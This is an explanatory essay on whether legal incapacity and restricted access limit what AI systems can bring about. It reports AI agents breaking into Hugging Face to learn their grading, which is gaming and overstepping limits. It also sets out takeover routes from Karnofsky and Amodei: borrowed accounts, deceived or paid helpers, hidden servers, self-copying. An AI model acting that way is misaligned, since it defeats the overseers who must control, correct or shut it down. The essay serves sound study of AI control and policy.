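# Do legal incapacity and restricted access limit what an AI system can bring about?

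## The limits in question and what counts as influence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has no legal standing of its own. It cannot own a flat, sign a lease in its own name or take a landlord to court. It usually works through computer accounts that belong to a person or a company, and it needs people for anything that requires physical work or a signature. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much these limits restrict what AI systems can bring about, partly because they use "limit" and "influence" in several senses.

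The question matters most for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes one in *AI and the Law* (2025) that books a holiday on a single instruction. The agent chooses a place, finds a hotel within the budget, buys the flights online and downloads the boarding passes. To do this, it uses the traveller's card, accounts and name rather than its own. An agent's operator is whoever runs it and gives it its tools and accounts.

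### Legal personhood and attribution

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle that commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. The bundle differs between kinds of person. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) calls a company's personhood "thin", because it does not include the right to vote, and a citizen's "thick".

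People and companies also acquire legal personhood differently. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish natural persons, whom the law recognises as already existing, from fictional persons, whom the law creates. "Fictional" here means created by a legal act, not imaginary. A legal act can also end a fictional person, as when a court dissolves a company. In some cases a court can instead look past the company to the people behind it. International law leaves states very little room to withdraw legal personhood from a human being.

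A company can make contracts, commit civil wrongs, sue and be sued, and it acts through agents who need not be its owners (Anderson, 2023, *The Sea Corporation*). Despite these legal powers, it needs somebody else to act for it. An AI agent can act without that help, at least on a computer, but has no legal powers.

In American maritime law, by Anderson's account, a ship can be liable for a contract or for negligence, sometimes even where its owner is not, and a fishing permit can in a sense belong to it. But a ship cannot bring a case. In *Steamboat Burns* (1869), a Missouri owner had defended a suit in his steamboat's name and then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court in the boat's name too. The Court dismissed it, holding that a state could not give the right to litigate in federal courts to an object "without sense, or reason, or legal capacity", though the owner could try again in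 his own name.

Scholars still disagree about whether such a ship is a person. Davies (*In Defense of Unpopular Virtues*) describes a doctrine that treats the ship as the true defendant, and acknowledges that the doctrine has been strongly criticized. Alexander and colleagues regard suits "against" ships as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. On either view, someone else has to go to court for the ship.

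An AI system has less legal standing than a ship. Alexander and colleagues found that, as of 2025, every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter classed AI systems as objects. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood since 2022, though according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the bans have very little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights there to lose. Delaware's legislature may consider a type of company that an AI agent could run without directors or staff, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), but the legal person would be the company, not the software.

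What an object does can still have legal consequences through attribution, the legal rule by which a system's act counts as the act of a person or company. When a dog bites or a car fails, courts look for an owner, maker or user to hold responsible, and they do the same with AI. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California provision, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. A bill in Ohio, as quoted in the post *ohio house bill 469*, would attribute any assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system. Attribution does not always succeed, and the Law Commission warns of "liability gaps", harms for which nobody is liable.

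An AI agent's lack of legal personhood often doesn't stop it from acting. When it emails a hotel to book a room, the email is sent and the hotel holds the room. The legal question is who the email and the booking should be attributed to.

### Accounts, credentials and permissions

Technical limits work differently, because a computer can refuse a request before anything happens.

An account is a computer system's record of a user. To use it, someone presents a credential, which is a password, key or token (a long string of characters that a program sends with each request). If the credential matches the system's records, the system processes the request as the account-holder's. It usually does not establish who or what sent the request, so a password works equally well for the owner, the owner's assistant, a thief or an AI agent. Many services therefore also ask for something harder to pass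 on, such as a code they send to a particular phone.

Account permissions determine which actions an agent can take once it has access to an account. They might let it read a folder but not delete from it, view a balance but not transfer money, or start one server but not fifty. Security engineers recommend least privilege, the practice of giving an account only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that drafts replies to customers needs permission to read the inbox but not to issue refunds.

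Root access is the highest level of permission on a machine or cloud account. Whoever has it on a machine can read and change every file, install programs, create new accounts, change the permissions of existing ones and usually edit the machine's own logs. An agent with root access can therefore lift most of the restrictions that the machine itself enforces, but this power does not extend to other systems. Root access on a company's server does not itself let the agent move money at the company's bank or alter a copy of the logs that another firm keeps.

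### Human intermediaries

A human intermediary is a person who does for an AI system what it is unable or not allowed to do itself. Physical tasks are the clearest case. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, chose its own moves but needed a person to place the stones. Construction, laboratory work and delivery also often need a person, unless a robot or an automated plant can do the job.

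Other intermediaries decide whether to consent to what an AI system produces. A doctor who checks a system's diagnosis before the patient hears it can change or reject it. The Law Commission places this case at one end of a range and customer-service chatbots, whose answers reach the public with almost nobody checking them first, at the other. Someone who signs a document may have considered its contents, or may have signed without judging them, as AlphaGo's assistant placed the stones without judging the moves.

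### Influence and formal power

Influence here means the difference a system's outputs and actions make to what happens in the world, whether or not the system has any right to make that difference. Measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without them.

A person can have influence without formal power. A finance minister's adviser has no vote, signs nothing and cannot spend government money, but the tax rate in the budget is the one she proposed, and it would have been different without her. It is also possible to have formal power with hardly any influence. If a mayor signs whatever his staff put before him, every order in the city takes effect by his authority, but the orders would be the same if someone with the same habit replaced him.

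Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of this gap. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and the effective control over decisions "real authority". In the model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only he finds out, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, she approves his proposal, because picking blindly would probably turn out worse. So if she finds out in one decision in ten and he does in nine in ten, his choice prevails 81 percent of the time. If she finds out in half of them, the figure falls to 45 percent.

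If the superior's favourite project would earn her *B*, deferring to the subordinate's favourite earns her on average only α*B*, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She can overrule him at any time, and Aghion and Tirole expect her to hold back only while he is much better informed and their aims do not clash too badly. Overload and urgent deadlines both shift real authority to the subordinate. The model is about people with careers and private interests, so it isn't evidence of how AI systems behave. Its arithmetic applies more easily to AI systems, since it requires only a reviewer who seldom has time to look and an adviser who nearly always has a proposal ready.

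### Five ways a limit can work

A gatekeeper is any person or organisation whose consent is required for an action, such as a bank, registrar, cloud provider or reviewer. A gatekeeper or rule can affect an action in five ways, and a single limit may combine several of them.

- It *prevents* the action if the action cannot go through by that route at all, as when an account lacks the permission.
- It *slows* the action if the action goes through later, as when a diagnosis waits for the doctor.
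- It makes the action *costly* if somebody has to spend more money or effort, or run a greater risk. An agent that must pay a person to make a delivery faces a limit of this kind.
- It makes the action *visible* if somebody learns of it or can look it up. English company law does this when it requires a company to name its directors and the people with significant control over it.
- It makes the action *reversible* if somebody can undo it or stop its effects afterwards. A provider can switch off a server. Nobody can make the readers of a leaked document forget it.

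Whether legal incapacity or restricted access "meaningfully limits" an AI system therefore has five answers, which can differ. A rule that doesn't prevent an action may still ensure that somebody notices it within a day. Visibility and reversibility also depend on people, since somebody must read the records and be prepared to use the off switch. Prevention always applies to a particular route, so if one bank refuses and another agrees, the first refusal has caused only a short delay.

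### Renting a server for a year

Suppose an AI agent rents a server in a provider's data centre and keeps it running for a year. Customers who rent a server commonly get root access to it, so the agent would have a machine on which the agent's operator had set none of the permissions.

Five limits stand in the way of the attempt, each enforced by its own gatekeeper. Their effect depends on whether the agent has only its own resources or someone, knowingly or not, lends it an account, a name or a card. Providers' requirements for new customers vary. In the table, the provider is assumed to check identity and take payment by card.

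| Step and gatekeeper | With only the agent's own resources | If somebody lends it what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Account (the provider, and the operator who sets permissions) | Prevents, if sign-up needs a phone or card that the agent does not have | No limit if the lent account may start servers; prevents if it may not |
| Identity check (the provider or a checking firm) | Prevents: the agent has no legal identity to prove | Slows, if staff review documents; costly to the lender, who risks his name; visible in the provider's records |
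| Payment (the card issuer or bank) | Prevents: the agent has no card or bank account of its own | Costly; visible on the statement; prevents above a spending cap; sometimes reversible by refund |
| Contract (the provider) | Does not by itself stop the server from starting, but the agent cannot be the customer in law | Visible, since there is a named customer; reversible, since the provider can end the contract under its terms |
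| Continued service (the provider, and whoever pays) | Reversible: the provider can switch the server off | Reversible by provider or lender; visible again with every bill |

Unlike the left-hand column, the right-hand column contains little that prevents an action. It mostly contains cost, visibility and the power to undo, and how much these matter depends on details. If a year's rental is billed monthly, the lender has twelve chances to notice the charge, but only one if it is paid in advance. A provider can end the rental by shutting the server down in March, but that does not recall what the agent sent from it in February.

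An AI system can act through someone else's account without that person agreeing to the specific action. If an operator gives its agent a cloud account for testing software, and that account can start servers, the agent can rent one without asking. The provider is paid under its contract, and its records list the operator as the customer.

### Three positions

The rest of the discussion considers three positions. The first is that the limits are real, because lasting effects in the world require consent at a series of steps, and an AI system that cannot own, sign or log in for itself depends on other people at each step. The second is that the limits are weak wherever many people, companies and governments could each lend the system what it lacks, because it needs only one willing lender for each missing thing. The third is that incapacity matters less than whether an identifiable person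 or company must answer for what the system does and has the power to stop it.

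## The case that the limits are real

People who hold that the limits are real doubt that an AI system can keep what it gains, though they accept that it can send an email or start a server. To have a lasting influence, a system needs money, computing power, accounts or people who carry out its requests. Others can take all of these away, and the system has no legal means of stopping them.

### Holdings that no court protects

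The legal argument starts from the difference between controlling a thing and owning it. An AI agent that knows the password to an account holding $50,000 can move the money, so it controls the money for the moment. An owner can also ask a court to order the money's return if somebody takes it. Lawyers call the right to bring such a case standing. *Tool or Colleague?* (2026), an essay against AI personhood, describes standing as what lets a person have a grievance heard without first persuading the court to listen. An AI system has no standing. If a stranger empties the account, the operator or the bank may sue him, but only on their own behalf.

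The agent could instead ask a person, say Ben, to hold the money in his own name and spend it as instructed. If Ben keeps it, the agent cannot sue him. English courts have faced a similar problem with gifts for the care of animals. In *Re Dean* (1889), a man had left £750 a year, for up to fifty years, to maintain his horses and hounds. The judge upheld the gift, although the animals could not sue the trustees for neglecting them. Many American states now let a court appoint someone to enforce a trust for an animal, but that enforcer is also a person who has to choose to act.

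Adding more people does not remove the problem, because the arrangement still lasts only as long as some legal person upholds it. Suppose Ben signs a contract with Carla that obliges him to pay her if he misuses the money. Carla can sue Ben, but the agent cannot make her do so, and if the two agree to split the money, it has no claim against either. Adding a company at the end of the chain helps only while the people who control it support the arrangement.

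An agent that cannot enforce a promise in court has to make the promise worth keeping. Suppose the agent pays Ben $1,000 each time he passes on a sum, and after each payment there is a 5 percent chance that it was the last, because the operator may shut the agent down. Ben can expect 20 payments, or $20,000. If he cares only about money, he will pass on $15,000 but keep $50,000 for himself. The agent can raise his fee, but the more likely it is to be shut down, the more it must pay to keep him honest. Ben would pass on larger sums if he were loyal or had a reputation to protect. The amount a system can safely leave with a self-interested holder is therefore limited, but well above zero.

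### Capability and power

The best-known version of the practical argument, which does not depend on courts, is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They mean the title phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. In their view, AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

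Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which the word "superintelligence" conflates. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. Power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. A program that writes flawless payment orders cannot move money until somebody connects it to a bank account. Capability and power can also differ in people. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, had rare technical ability but died poor.

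The distinction between capability and power changes where safety work should go. Many writers on superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the system's aims match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate instead on preventing the system from gaining power.

They therefore favour least-privilege access. They object to designs that give a model extensive personal information so that it can judge what its user intends, because this breaks least privilege and creates a new way for personal data to leak. They also do not rely on a person approving every action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect that arrangement to fail in most settings, either because the reviewer will start approving actions without scrutiny or because customers will choose a less safe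 product without the reviews.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, restates the argument. It says that a long causal chain runs from a gain in capability to an effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The guide adds that control without alignment is possible and does not seem particularly hard.

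The words in the brackets join a fact to a recommendation. An external limit exists only where somebody has set one. "External" also covers different kinds of limits. Becoming a better programmer does not by itself get a system a landlord's consent to a lease, but it may well help the system find a flaw in the software that guards a server, although that software is just as external to it.

Narayanan also points to the many bottlenecks between capability and impact. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he says that they apply to good and bad effects alike and that transformation will take decades. His explanation fits the good effects better. A hospital must get many things right to benefit from AI, including training, records, insurance and staff habits, but somebody who wants to damage the hospital may need only one of them to go wrong. *A guide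 to understanding AI as normal technology* itself treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate, and notes that a reader may accept one without the other. Slow adoption by businesses is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent could not misuse the access it has.

The 2025 guide argues that external bottlenecks would hold even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones again. But it concedes in a note that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some such break occurs.

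An incident in July 2026 challenged the theory. During a test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. They had no legal standing and no permission from Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply that existing engineering methods would have prevented the attack, though they accept that control is not a solved problem.

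That reply is consistent with their distinction between capability and power, since the agents did only what their surroundings allowed. But it weakens the position in practice. If one of the leading AI companies had the known methods available and still did not use them well enough, access can remain unrestricted even when it is easy to restrict in principle.

### Dependence on suppliers

An AI system depends on people to supply its servers and electricity, pay for both and replace parts that fail. Any of these people can shut the system down without persuading it, understanding it or going to court. The system stops as soon as the machine it runs on stops, whereas a person whose bank freezes her account can live for a while on cash and help from friends.

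The supply of processing power is also concentrated. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy describes how organisations have moved from running their own data centres to renting capacity in very large ones from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A handful of companies can therefore refuse service to many customers.

The need for several suppliers at once strengthens the argument. Suppose a system depends on four suppliers, none of which it can replace, and each has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing in any given month. If they decide independently, the system has a 62 percent chance of still running after a year. With a 5 percent monthly chance, that falls to about 9 percent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that no supplier can be replaced.

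Suppliers also have to know that an agent needs to be stopped. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and on July 20 the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but it did not yet know that it should. An ordinary hosting company would know even less about an agent using an account that someone had lent it.

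Preparation for such a case is also incomplete. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on how to respond once control is lost. He proposes plans for containing the system and neutralising the threat, and infrastructure and institutions that can withstand the damage. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, doubts that people could still shut such a system down by the time they tried.

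### The case against AI personhood as evidence

Lawyers and engineers have fought hard against legal personhood for AI systems, which they would have little reason to do if the status were worthless to such a system. In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them liable for any damage they caused. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts, and later EU proposals dropped it. Because a robot can pay for damage only out of property that it owns or that somebody has set aside for it, the status would probably have brought some power to hold assets.

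In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects personhood to shield AI companies from liability for what their systems do and to entrench developers' political power. He sees an early sign in a 2024 lawsuit that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide brought against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech, not only human speakers.

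American courts have also declined to treat ability as a reason for legal status. In the 2010s the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal welfare organisation, asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. Its lawyers cited evidence of self-awareness, goal-directed behaviour and communication. An appellate court answered that these abilities did not give a chimpanzee the capacity to bear legal duties. The suits failed, and the animals remained at their owners' disposal. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge who is open to rights for AI, worries about the same result for software. In a passage that Ehrett quotes, she asks whether people would tell a thinking, unhappy system that it was "effectively chattel", meaning movable property.

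Not all of this opposition is evidence for the first position. Ehrett fears that companies would escape liability, but that concern would be just as serious if the software itself gained nothing. *Tool or Colleague?* objects on largely conceptual grounds that people must decide whether AI is an instrument for their own purposes or a being whose purposes they have to respect, because it cannot be both. That objection would also stand if personhood had no practical value.

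The chimpanzee cases are better evidence that lacking legal personhood matters, because it determined where two animals would live. But Kiko and Tommy were caged and had no way out except through a court, whereas an AI agent with a working password may be able to leave without a court's permission.

### What secrecy and time change

A lack of standing matters only when there is a dispute. An agent that stores a copy of itself on a forgotten server needs no court until somebody finds the copy. People also keep valuable things without legal protection. Courts will not enforce a debt between drug dealers, which makes the trade more violent, raises prices and leads dealers to work mainly with people they already trust, but the trade continues. The argument from unenforceable holdings therefore shows only that an AI system cannot keep property securely against someone who knows about it and wants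 it. The system might still keep property in secret, or through a holder who profits from the arrangement.

Defenders of the position can answer that a system becomes harder to hide as it grows. A small balance in an unused account may go unchallenged forever. But to turn that balance into a hundred rented servers, the system has to deal with a hosting company and a payment firm, and each new deal gives someone another chance to ask who the customer is. This argument is persuasive for anything that needs buildings, staff or large payments. It is weaker for software that spreads to machines whose owners do not check them, because spreading that way requires nobody's consent.

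An AI system's dependence on suppliers is harder to get around, because cutting off the electricity stops a hidden machine as surely as a registered one. Of the arguments for this position, this one comes closest to showing that a system cannot keep power at all, but it holds only if people know where the machine is and agree to cut it off. Until then the system keeps running, possibly for years if someone pays the bills on time and nobody reads the logs.

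An AI system that becomes more capable need not become more powerful. Its power depends on the permissions, tools and connections its operator has given it. This limit is conditional, because an operator can greatly expand that access in an afternoon.

### Influence without possessions

All of this concerns what a system can keep, but a system can change the world through a single act or piece of advice without keeping anything. The finance minister's adviser shaped the budget but owns no part of it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to own a server or any money.

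The defenders' best reply is that this kind of influence lasts only as long as other people allow it. An adviser loses her influence when the minister stops listening, and a chatbot loses its influence over a customer who closes the window. An agent that leaks a document cannot decide what the readers do with it. To steer events over years, a system has to respond when people push back, and it can do that only while someone keeps granting it access. This reply is a good answer to the fear of an AI system that governs, but a weaker one to concerns about a single decision with long effects, because a tax rate set on an adviser's recommendation stays in force after she has gone.

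The philosopher Adam Bales gives another reason to doubt the largest fears in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He observes that most of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast power, but neglects to show that people would lose theirs as a result. A radical loss of human power would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, which he regards as speculative. His point is compatible with AI systems having a great deal of ordinary influence, harmful or not.

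Another reply is that many capable systems may never try to accumulate resources. According to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a system that persistently pursues an unbounded goal would favour acquiring resources and preserving itself, but high capability does not require such a goal, and designers can choose others. However, this reply creates a problem for the legal argument, because being unable to own property does not hold back an agent whose short, bounded task gives it no use for property.

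For harm that an AI system could do without owning anything, Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on incapacity than on what they call resilience. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes resilience as policymaking that adapts quickly to unforeseen effects, rather than trying to predict or prevent every harm. Resilience works better for deleted records, which a hospital can restore from a backup, than for copied ones.

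## The case that the limits are weak when many people and organisations are involved

An AI system that depends on other people does not usually depend on any particular one of them. If a hosting company turns an agent away, other companies also rent out servers, and if one person will not lend his name, another might. People who think the limits are weak build their case on this. The case has four premises:

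1. Someone who holds a legal or technical power can almost always use it on an AI system's behalf.
2. Very many people, companies and governments hold such powers.
3. The system needs only some of them to agree, and they need not know what they are agreeing to.
4. Those who agree may gain by it, so a refusal by everyone else does not settle the matter.

If all four are true, a list of the things an AI system cannot do for itself is a poor guide to what it can bring about. The argument also works only if the borrowed powers are available at the same time. If Dana lends an agent her cloud account on Monday but changes the password on Thursday, the agent can no longer use the account when Eli offers on Friday to pay the bill.

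### A workforce with human allies

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) is the clearest early statement of this view. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagines a system that arrives around 2036 and can do any intellectual work a person can do remotely from a computer.

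His answer depends on how many copies of the system could run. He estimates that developing it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used to develop the system could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year each. The US armed forces, including reserves, have less than a hundredth as many people. The copies could then earn money to pay for more hardware.

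Many of Karnofsky's readers think that having no bodies would be a decisive weakness for AI systems. He replies that people on Earth would be right to worry if a population of highly skilled humans, about as large as ours, lived on another planet and tried to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The attackers could make money by trading, operate robots remotely and recruit allies.

In his account, the allies would also get around the systems' legal incapacity by renting servers and buying property for what he calls an "AI headquarters", where the systems could run safe from shutdown. He expects the authorities to have great difficulty detecting the headquarters because it would officially belong to people. Some allies would help because the systems had deceived or threatened them, and others in return for a promise of better treatment later.

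An AI system does not always need an ally. Karnofsky notes that customers can generally rent server time without appearing in person, so a system could pose as a customer. It might also exploit security holes in the servers of the company that runs it and make them appear to be doing useful work. The company would then be hosting the system's project without knowing it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that has no body but can use a computer to order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. He expects its developer to be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls the lack of a body the best counterargument to his claim that such systems could take over the world, but replies that people already do a great deal for others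 they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AI systems could manipulate "or simply pay" people to do physical work.

An AI system that can pay people can get their help through ordinary transactions, without recruiting them as allies. A courier paid to deliver a parcel needs no sympathy for the sender and may not know that the sender is an AI system. But a person or company with a bank account usually has to lend the system the money first.

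The two accounts are not independent, because Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. He says so in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

### Whether many AI systems would check one another

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might restrain each other. Karnofsky considers this "balance of power" a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but not to his. He argues that if AI systems share goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of each side.

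That reply follows from his starting assumption that "for some weird reason" people consistently design AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves whether and why this would happen to later essays, and argues only about what such systems could do. The assumption settles the balance-of-power question in advance, because cooperating systems could find help at any of a hundred AI companies. Without that cooperation, a system at one company might detect and block a system at another.

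Critics of the essay have focused on this assumption. They ask why systems that different companies built for different purposes would share a goal. They also point out that the systems would need human helpers, who are in limited supply, and so would have to compete for them. A person one system tried to recruit could take the offer to a rival, or to the police.

AI systems with different goals could still form a coalition, as people with conflicting interests do when they expect a shared benefit. Amodei gives a different reason for doubting the balance of power. AI companies use broadly similar training methods, and training is so expensive that nearly all systems may derive from a handful of base models. A method that fails in one system may therefore fail in many at once. But systems can share a flaw without cooperating. A thousand agents that are equally careless with passwords would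 cause a thousand separate leaks without any common plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all OpenAI's, so that incident is weak evidence about systems from rival companies.

Amodei also rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power. He thinks this assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more complicated. He still finds it plausible that some systems will be destructive in a coherent, persistent way.

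The claim about several hundred million copies has drawn criticism too. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, although computing has been getting cheaper. Critics also doubt that any employer could use so many new researchers at once, because somebody has to divide up the work, and a new medicine still has to go through trials and win approval.

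These are good reasons to expect events to unfold more slowly and messily, but they only slightly weaken the four premises. An agent that needs one server needs only one lender to get it, however many copies of the agent exist. Karnofsky himself describes such a case, in which people deliberately keep human-level AI scarce. A single system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruits a few people and has them rent more machines. To an outsider, the operation might look like a small firm running trading strategies.

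Another criticism is that the essay ignores rivalry between states. The United States and China would each fear the other getting human-level AI first, and each might keep its own systems in guarded sites with their own power supply. Guards would make it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere. But a government that builds such a site for its AI has built most of what Karnofsky means by a headquarters, and it has a strong motive to keep the site running.

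Some critics expect people to unite against an AI takeover because nearly everyone would lose by it, whereas many fighters in a civil war hope to win something. Karnofsky replies that the scale of the threat could remain unclear until the systems were too strong to attack safely. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he is more hopeful about a kind of balance of power in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals today.

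### Access that nobody had to seize

The argument also applies to AI systems with no hostile aims. Suppose two online shops use AI agents to handle complaints. The first has an employee approve every refund, which takes two days. The second lets its agent refund up to $200 immediately, and customers start to prefer it, so the first shop gives its agent the same permission. A year later the second shop lets its agent choose suppliers, and the first soon follows. Both agents can now commit large sums, though the shops didn't plan this and the agents didn't ask for it.

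Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that as AI systems become better and faster at choosing investments and managing supplies, firms across the economy that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that give up control. They expect managers who resist this shift to lose out eventually too. Governments could intervene, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion.

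The process also makes access harder to withdraw. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), once AI-run operations set the pace, organisations need more AI to keep up, and switching it off becomes increasingly expensive. The owner of the first shop could cancel her agent's permissions in a minute, but if she has dismissed the staff who handled refunds and suppliers, she would have to close the shop while she hired new ones.

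Both works are forecasts, and the mechanism they describe operates only if wider access is profitable and the harm it causes comes late or falls on somebody else. If the second shop's agent gives away $100,000 in fraudulent refunds, both owners have a reason to tighten permissions. A bank may even attract customers by being strict. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the opposing position, also expect customers to choose less safe products that skip human review, so the two sides agree about this pressure more than their conclusions suggest.

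AI developers face competitive pressure as well. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. He worries that companies will drop such filters to save money. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its filters whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone kept them. He takes a similar view of building powerful AI. If one company holds back, he writes, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

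Events in July 2026 give this view mixed support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training. A developer will therefore sometimes hold back while its rivals continue, at least after a serious scare.

The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Although this request falls far short of slowing down, it shows that competitors can recognise a shared problem. Their appeal to a government is also what one would expect if they did not trust each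 other to act alone.

### Where few hold the power or helpers are easy to find

The first premise, that a holder can use almost any power on a system's behalf, is the least open to doubt of the four. The exceptions are narrower than they look. For example, a citizen cannot send an AI agent to vote in her place, but she can vote as it recommends. However, the premise does not show that the system itself gains the power, because the holder can stop at any time, as Ben could with the agent's money.

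Whether "very many" people hold a power depends on the power. Many companies make DNA to order, for example, and US federal law does not require them to check what they are making. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. The two refusals would barely have delayed a customer willing to try another supplier. No AI system placed those orders, but one working through someone's account would have dealt with the same suppliers.

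Other powers are held by only a few organisations. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), five companies control the foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many other AI products run. An agent that needed the consent of one of these companies would have only five to try, and governments could watch them all. Amodei's own proposals rely on such scarcity. He wants democracies to deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and says that such export controls "appear to mostly just work". They could not work if a buyer had thousands of sellers to try and needed only one to agree.

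This makes the third premise, that the system needs only some holders to agree, the weakest of the four. When a power has few holders, the system may need most of them to agree, or one in particular. But having few holders also has a drawback, because each one that agrees gives the system far more. One of the five companies could give an agent more computing power than a thousand ordinary account-holders together.

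The premise is also weak where helpers are easy to find and stop. A court can jail someone who rents servers for an AI system or freeze their accounts, even though it cannot jail the system. Anyone who knowingly helps the system is also a potential witness. Karnofsky's headquarters is especially vulnerable, since its human owners would have to pay for land and electricity for years, under their own names or those of companies they controlled.

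Unwitting helpers are harder to deter. A hosting company, for example, has no reason to fear a contract it believes is routine. Investigators also have much longer to uncover a plan that needs one person's help for three years than one that needs thirty people for an afternoon each. None of the four premises provides evidence of how often people agree to such requests, knowingly or not.

Having many possible lenders also helps an AI system less when they influence each other. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees rises quickly with their number. But hosting companies may share a blacklist, and banks in the same country answer to the same regulator, so one refusal can lead to many. With legislatures, a refusal by one may instead make others more likely to agree. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argues that places competing for company registrations have a reason to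 permit what their neighbours forbid.

The fourth premise, that refusal by the rest does not stop the agent, holds only while the rest cannot penalise the lender for agreeing. A company that hosts an agent its competitors have expelled still needs a bank, an internet connection and other customers. If it loses these, the agent's fees may no longer make up for the loss.

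## The case that accountability matters more than incapacity

Defenders of the third position think that denying an AI system legal powers does little by itself, because the system can borrow them. In their view, its influence is limited because an identifiable person or company must answer for the result. Someone who is liable for whatever an AI system does with his account has a reason to refuse to lend it, or at least to watch how the system uses it.

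People who emphasize accountability disagree about who should be held accountable. Some want to hold the people who build and run AI systems liable, which doesn't require AI personhood. Others want to give AI-run entities legal status so that a court or regulator can fine, suspend or dissolve them.

### Liability for operators and developers

American hacking law shows why existing rules may not hold the people behind an AI agent accountable. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation. As Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson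 that he would not look to the current statute to bring a charge.

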